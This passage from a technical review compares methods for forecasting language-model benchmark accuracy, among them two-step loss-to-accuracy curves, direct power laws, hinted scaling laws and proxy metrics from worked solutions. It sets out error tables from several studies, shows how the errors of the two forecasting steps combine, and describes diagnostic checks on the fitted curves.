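| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| WinoGrande | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

Even with the exact future loss as input, the logistic curve predicted accuracy on MMLU and BoolQ only slightly better than a constant did. No method did well on BoolQ, where the lowest error, from the broken neural scaling law, was 5.2 points.

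Most of the 66 tasks are subjects within one benchmark, MMLU. The published averages match the figures for individual benchmarks only if each of MMLU's 57 subjects counts as a separate task, which gives MMLU 86% of the weight. This does not explain the gap, which also appears on the other nine benchmarks, where the average errors are 3.6 and 1.8 points.

NeuNeu was also better at predicting which of two models with different training configurations would finish with the higher score. It was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic and 50% for chance. Its uncertainty estimates were close to correct, since ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. When Hu and colleagues withheld 13 tasks from its training, it still predicted results on them better than logistic curves fitted to those same tasks.

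The logistic curve did worst on unfamiliar models. Hu and colleagues tested it on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and on OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines a transformer with recurrent layers. Its error on these models was about four times as large as on new seeds of familiar DataDecide runs. The broken neural scaling law, a more flexible curve, did about as badly.

NeuNeu kept about 90% of its improvement over the logistic when its only input was past accuracies. Token probabilities supplied the other 10%, and replacing them with average probabilities gave no benefit over accuracies alone. Hu and colleagues conclude that the logistic formula is too restrictive. A simpler explanation also fits their results. Each run may have its own offset from the shared curve, which can be estimated from the early accuracies. The logistic was fitted as one curve for 24 corpora, even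 though the relation between validation loss and accuracy changes with the corpus, and its predictions did not use the new run's accuracies. A fairer comparison would shift each logistic to match the accuracies from the first 20% of the run.

The result is therefore weaker evidence against a forecast like the ladder study's, which uses one data mixture and task loss. NeuNeu also cannot replace such a forecast before training begins, because it needs the first fifth of the run it predicts.

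### Checks that reveal failure early

The first check is how far the scores are above the floor. On a four-option test with 1,000 questions, a score has to exceed 27.7% to be two standard errors above nominal chance, and the measured floor may be higher or lower than that. Even scores clearly above the floor may not be enough to determine the whole curve. On the lower bend, where the logistic is almost an exponential, the data determine the product (u − c) exp(k L0) but not the ceiling u and the midpoint L0 separately. For example, suppose two curves have a floor of 25% and a steepness of 5, but the first has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of 0.60, while the second has a ceiling of 62.5% and a midpoint of 0.74. They differ by less than 0.2 points at a loss of 1.2, but at 0.5 the first gives 72% and the second 54%. If the small models all lie on the lower bend, a narrow range around the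 forecast is more likely to reflect the assumptions of the fit than the data.

The next step is to check that accuracy rises as loss falls in each half of the loss range and within individual runs, except where scores are still at the floor. A score that drops well below the measured floor suggests a distractor task or a mistake in the answer key, and reading a few dozen of the questions that models get wrong will often show which. Repeating the check separately on easy and hard questions also helps, using one set of models to sort the questions and another to measure the trend.

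Averaging the checkpoints' residuals (measured accuracy minus the fitted curve's accuracy) by model size shows whether the curve's errors vary with size. If the averages were −1 point for 150M models and +1 point for 1B models, extending the trend linearly in the logarithm of size would imply that the forecast for a 7B model is about 3 points too low. A curve of the wrong shape can produce the same pattern, because larger models also tend to have lower losses. Comparing sizes only at losses that both reached separates an effect of size from a badly shaped curve. Averaging the residuals by corpus shows whether different training data need different curves.

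None of these checks can predict a jump that lies beyond the data, but for the lettered format, the ranked-answer score gives some warning. If a model scores 40% on MMLU when the program ranks the answer texts and 25% when the model has to pick a letter, the lettered score understates the model's ability. A logistic curve fitted to the lettered scores will then probably underestimate accuracy at lower losses.

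## How forecasts through loss compare with other methods

A developer planning a model knows neither its loss nor its accuracy, so the useful test of a two-step forecast is its error after both steps. Some methods predict accuracy without using pretraining loss, and they did better in several published comparisons.

### The ladder study's full forecasts

Bhagia and colleagues used 5.2 × 10^21 operations for their ladder, or 3.2% of the compute for the 7B target and 1.3% of the compute for the 13B target. The table shows their errors with task loss. The third column gives the error, converted here from relative error, of the logistic curve alone when it receives the 7B model's true loss. The last two columns give the errors of the full forecasts.

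| Benchmark | Error in 7B loss | Curve alone, 7B (points) | Full forecast, 7B (points) | Full forecast, 13B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 3.8 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
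| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 4.7 | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Average | 5.2% | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Bhagia and colleagues' main claim is that their forecasts were within 2 points of actual accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa for both the 7B and 13B targets, although the HellaSwag error at 13B was slightly larger. When they cut the ladder's compute to 0.1% of the 7B target's, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%.

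They later used the same ladder to forecast a 32B model trained on 6 trillion tokens, with nearly 600 times the compute of the largest ladder run. The errors were larger overall and again high on the two ARC benchmarks, but those on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa stayed within 3 points.

Meta's Llama 3 team had made a forecast of this kind in 2024, but only for ARC-Challenge. It judged the prediction for its 405-billion-parameter model quite accurate, though slightly too low. ARC-Challenge is also the benchmark on which the ladder did worst. The Llama team could use results from the older Llama 2 models, which covered more of the curve, and this may account for some of the difference. Still, one forecast on one benchmark is little evidence of how often the method works.

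### How the errors of the two steps combine

Let L be the true loss, L̂ the forecast loss and f the fitted curve. The error of the full forecast has two parts:

f(L̂) − true accuracy = [f(L̂) − f(L)] + [f(L) − true accuracy]

The first bracket is the effect of the error in the loss, roughly the slope of the curve times (L̂ − L). The second is the error of the curve itself.

The forecast for the 13B model on ARC-Challenge was 11.1 points too low, an error of 17.5% relative to the model's actual accuracy of about 63%. Step one predicted a loss of about 0.77 bits per byte, 9.4% above the true loss of about 0.70. The curve falls by about 1.15 points of accuracy per 0.01 of loss in this region, so the loss error of 0.066 lowered the forecast by about 7.6 points. The remaining roughly 3.5 points came from the curve. The 7B error divides similarly, with 5.7 points from the loss and 4.7 from the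 curve.

The errors from the two steps can also cancel, as they did on BoolQ and WinoGrande. On Social IQa, the forecast loss for the 7B model was too high, which lowered the predicted accuracy by about 4 points. The curve overestimated accuracy by 2.8 points, so the final error was 1.2 points. Something similar happened on PIQA. Two of the four best forecasts therefore look more accurate than the steps behind them, and the errors might not cancel for a different target.

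When the curve is shallow, errors in the predicted loss have less effect on the predicted accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss for the 13B model was off by 18.5%, but the predicted accuracy was off by only 4.7%.

The large loss errors on ARC-Challenge probably come from how the fit treated model size. According to the fitted equation, making the 1.3B model infinitely large would lower its loss by only about 0.045, so the equation underestimated how much the larger models would improve. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a simpler version of step one that uses only compute. It fitted the ladder models less closely, but reduced the 13B loss error on ARC-Challenge from 9.4% to 3.5%. On MMLU, however, it raised the error from 0.2% to 5.2%.

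### Predicting accuracy without loss

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, the Apple team argues that compounding errors are a reason to skip the loss. Its direct forecast uses the power law

−log(Q′) = A/C^α

where Q′ is rescaled accuracy (0 for a guesser, 1 for a perfect model). For the comparison below, the team fitted each method to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and tested it on larger ones.

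| Method | Relative error | Absolute error | R² on the fitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 2.0% | 1.5 points | 0.986 |
| Direct, broken neural scaling law | 2.7% | 2.0 points | 0.993 |
| Two-step, logistic | 6.4% | 4.7 points | 0.974 |
| Two-step, straight line | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 0.943 |

The paper describes these figures as averages over all its benchmarks, but the figures for the direct methods match the individual results only when those are averaged over ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. Over all twelve benchmarks, some of which require written answers, the power law's error is 4.7%. The comparison with the two-step forecast therefore seems to cover only those five multiple-choice tests.

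The Apple team also writes that the two-step methods often fitted the smaller runs better but extrapolated worse. On average, however, the two-step methods fitted the smaller runs worse too, so errors that grow during extrapolation can't fully explain their poor results.

The team replaced A/C^α with A/N^α + B/D^β, the loss equation from step one without its constant E, to also cover overtrained models. It tested this version on the largest runs and on all runs with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study. The average error was 1.8 points, or 6.4%.

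Both studies from the Allen Institute for AI found that direct fits did much worse than two-step forecasts. Magnusson and colleagues put the scaling law for loss inside the logistic formula and fitted the result directly to accuracy. This gave a relative error of about 43%, compared with 6.5% for their basic two-step forecast. Bhagia and colleagues tried a similar combination, which did worse than the two-step forecast on MMLU, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. Its average error was more than 30 points, so some of the fits must have failed completely. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted formula did not depend on model size.

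### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Apple team | Magnusson and colleagues | Bhagia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of direct forecast | 2.0% | about 43% | over 30 points |
| Error of two-step forecast | 6.4% | 6.5% | 5.2% (7B), 5.8% (13B) |
| Constants in the direct formula | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Finished runs for the direct fit | dozens | 13 per corpus | 16 |
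| Floor | measured on tiny models | fitted | fitted |
| Runs close to chance | left out | kept | kept |
| Compute of target relative to largest fitted run | up to 6.7 times | 2.3 times | about 80 and 200 times |

The length of the extrapolation does not explain the conflict. The direct fits in *DataDecide* failed even though the 1B target used only 2.3 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit.

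The formulas are also more alike than they seem. Gadre and colleagues' exponential curve, written for rescaled accuracy, is Q′ = K exp(−γL). If loss follows L = E + B/C^α, then

Q′ = K exp(−γE) × exp(−γB/C^α)

When K exp(−γE) equals 1, this is exactly the Apple team's power law, with A = γB. The direct law therefore has the same form as a two-step forecast that uses an exponential curve and assumes accuracy reaches 100% with unlimited compute. The direct logistic in the other two studies has nearly the same form for weak models, but its floor, ceiling and leading factor are free parameters.

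Those free constants are the most likely cause of the failures. Bhagia and colleagues fitted seven constants to 16 finished runs. Magnusson and colleagues also fitted seven, two of them redundant, to 13 model sizes per corpus, and many of those models were so small that they scored near chance and gave little information about the rise in accuracy. The two-step forecast avoids this problem because it fits the curve to hundreds of intermediate checkpoints. A formula with many constants can still do well if it has enough runs to fit. The broken neural scaling law has six constants and did well in the Apple study, where it had dozens of runs.

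Leaving out runs close to chance probably made less difference. The Apple team kept every run that scored above chance when fitting the broken neural scaling law, and that law's forecasts were still much better than the two-step ones. Measuring the floor in advance gave the direct power law an advantage over the two-step logistic, whose floor the team estimated from the data. But an error of several points in the floor often changes a forecast for a strong model by only a point or two, which would not fully explain a gap of 3.2 points.

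The failed fits are therefore weak evidence against direct forecasts in general. The Apple results also don't establish that a direct forecast would beat a two-step one over a range as long as the ladder's. The Apple team varied the cutoff between small and large runs, and its power law kept relative error below 10% with much smaller runs than the two-step methods needed. But each of those tests averages over near and distant targets. Fitting the two-constant law to the DataDecide models and to the 16 ladder runs would be a more direct test.

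### Direct forecasts for harder tasks and other models

A direct forecast has no trend to extrapolate if all the small models score at the floor. *Hinted Scaling Laws* deals with this by making the questions easier in steps, either by showing the model part of a worked solution or by mixing its predictions with those of a stronger model. It then fits one S-curve to accuracy as a function of both compute and the amount of help, and sets the help to zero to get the forecast.

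On GSM8K mathematics problems, forecasting with hints predicted the 25.9% score of a model trained with 10^23 operations to within 3 points, using models trained with at most a thousandth of that compute. An ordinary direct fit to the same models was 13 points too low. The best version of the method needs a stronger model with the solution in its prompt. The main tests covered GSM8K, competition mathematics and expert questions, so it is unclear how much hints would improve forecasts on benchmarks like HellaSwag, where small models already score above chance.

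In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a direct S-curve to estimate the accuracy that only about 2% of models exceed at a given pretraining budget, after further training for use as assistants or for other tasks. For 10^24 operations, the estimate is 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The estimate helps set a budget, but it doesn't predict a particular model's score. Among models straight from pretraining, they found that those with more compute often scored lower than those with less. A direct law for one family, like the Apple team's, may therefore not hold for another.

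### Forecasting a score or choosing an option

Developers often need to know only which of two corpora will produce the better model. An error that affects both forecasts equally doesn't matter for that decision.

The simplest way to choose a corpus is to train one small model on each candidate and pick the corpus whose model scores highest. In *DataDecide*, about 80% of corpus pairs had the same order with 150-million-parameter models as with 1B models, averaged over ten benchmarks. Each small model needed about 2% of the compute of its 1B counterpart.

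Magnusson and colleagues compared ranking at one model size with eight scaling-law methods, six two-step and two direct. They fitted each method to many combinations of at least three model sizes and counted the compute used to train every model in the fit. None of the eight gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking at one size, and the best only matched it.

A forecast uses more information than a score at a single size, but extrapolation magnifies noise. Suppose a developer tests each corpus at two model sizes and draws a straight line through the scores, y1 and y2, to forecast the score at a target size one equal step further on a logarithmic scale. The forecast is 2 × y2 − y1. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the forecast's error has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 points. For two corpora whose true scores differ by 2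 points at every size, ranking by y2 identifies the better corpus 92% of the time, while ranking by the forecasts does so only 74% of the time. Fitting more sizes reduces the added error, but training those models also takes compute.

Extrapolation can outperform ranking at one size only if the order of the corpora changes between the small models and the target, a change that ranking at one size always misses. The 80% result suggests that lasting crossovers were fairly uncommon in *DataDecide*. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends cross but found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise. Their target was only about eight times the size of the 150M models, and a wider gap would give the order more opportunity to change.

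The average combines benchmarks with very different results. On ARC-Easy, small models predicted decisions with as little as a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. On HellaSwag, Social IQa and WinoGrande, decisions improved little with extra compute until it passed a threshold, then improved steadily. On BoolQ, the only models that did better than a trivial guess were partly trained 1B models.

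Decision accuracy also counts every pair equally. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly identical corpora makes almost no difference to a developer, so 80% accuracy could be good enough or quite poor, depending on which 20% of pairs are wrong.

### Measurements from worked solutions

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026) replaces ordinary loss with measurements on written solutions to the benchmark's problems. The solutions can come from people, but in the experiments they came from strong language models. The candidate model reads each solution without writing anything, and at every token the researchers record how well it predicted what came next. They then take a weighted average over the tokens:

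proxy = Σt (weight t × measurement t) / Σt weight t

Combining ten measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxies. The measurements include loss, the rank of the correct token, and whether that token was among the model's five most probable choices. A weak model may never solve a problem by itself but still predict many of the steps in someone else's solution, so a proxy can show differences even when accuracy is at its minimum.

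The first test ranked 18 models from six families on difficult reasoning benchmarks. A linear combination of the 80 proxies, fitted on four benchmarks and tested on two others, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, compared with 0.36 for loss on FineWeb. The test set included the models used for fitting, but their scores on the two test benchmarks were not used in the fit.

The second test used the 25 corpora of *DataDecide*. The best proxy was top-five accuracy with more weight on common tokens. Measured on the smallest models, with about 4 million parameters, it ranked over 85% of the pairs correctly using a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed more than a tenth of the target's compute to do as well. However, the researchers picked the best of 80 proxies using the same corpora on which they reported its result, so some of its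 lead could be luck. A developer with new corpora would have to choose a proxy without knowing which one ranks them best.

The third test followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, during pretraining. For each of the ten OLMES benchmarks, the researchers fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. They compared a proxy with two baselines, an exponential curve that predicts accuracy from FineWeb loss and an S-curve that predicts it from the logarithm of training steps. The errors below are in percentage points.

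| Benchmark | Proxy | FineWeb loss | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy had the lowest error on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. On ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA it was clearly worse than the better baseline, though the paper describes it as comparable to the baselines on all the benchmarks outside those five.

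The loss baseline is also weaker than the ladder study's method because it uses loss on general web text instead of task loss, and an exponential instead of a logistic. On HellaSwag, the forecast from FineWeb loss was too high, probably because an exponential has no upper bend. The ladder's full forecasts for the same benchmark missed by only 1.2 and 2.1 points, despite extrapolating much further in compute. The comparison is therefore a reason to avoid the exponential on HellaSwag, but it does not show that the proxy would beat a logistic curve with task loss.

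The curves for the proxy and for FineWeb loss also appear to use values measured at the final checkpoint, which a developer would not have at training step 80,000. If so, their errors come only from step two. The proxy-metric study tested the other step, forecasting the proxies, separately on six reasoning benchmarks. It extended the proxies from the first 350,000 training steps to about four times as much training, with an average error of 3% of each proxy's range.
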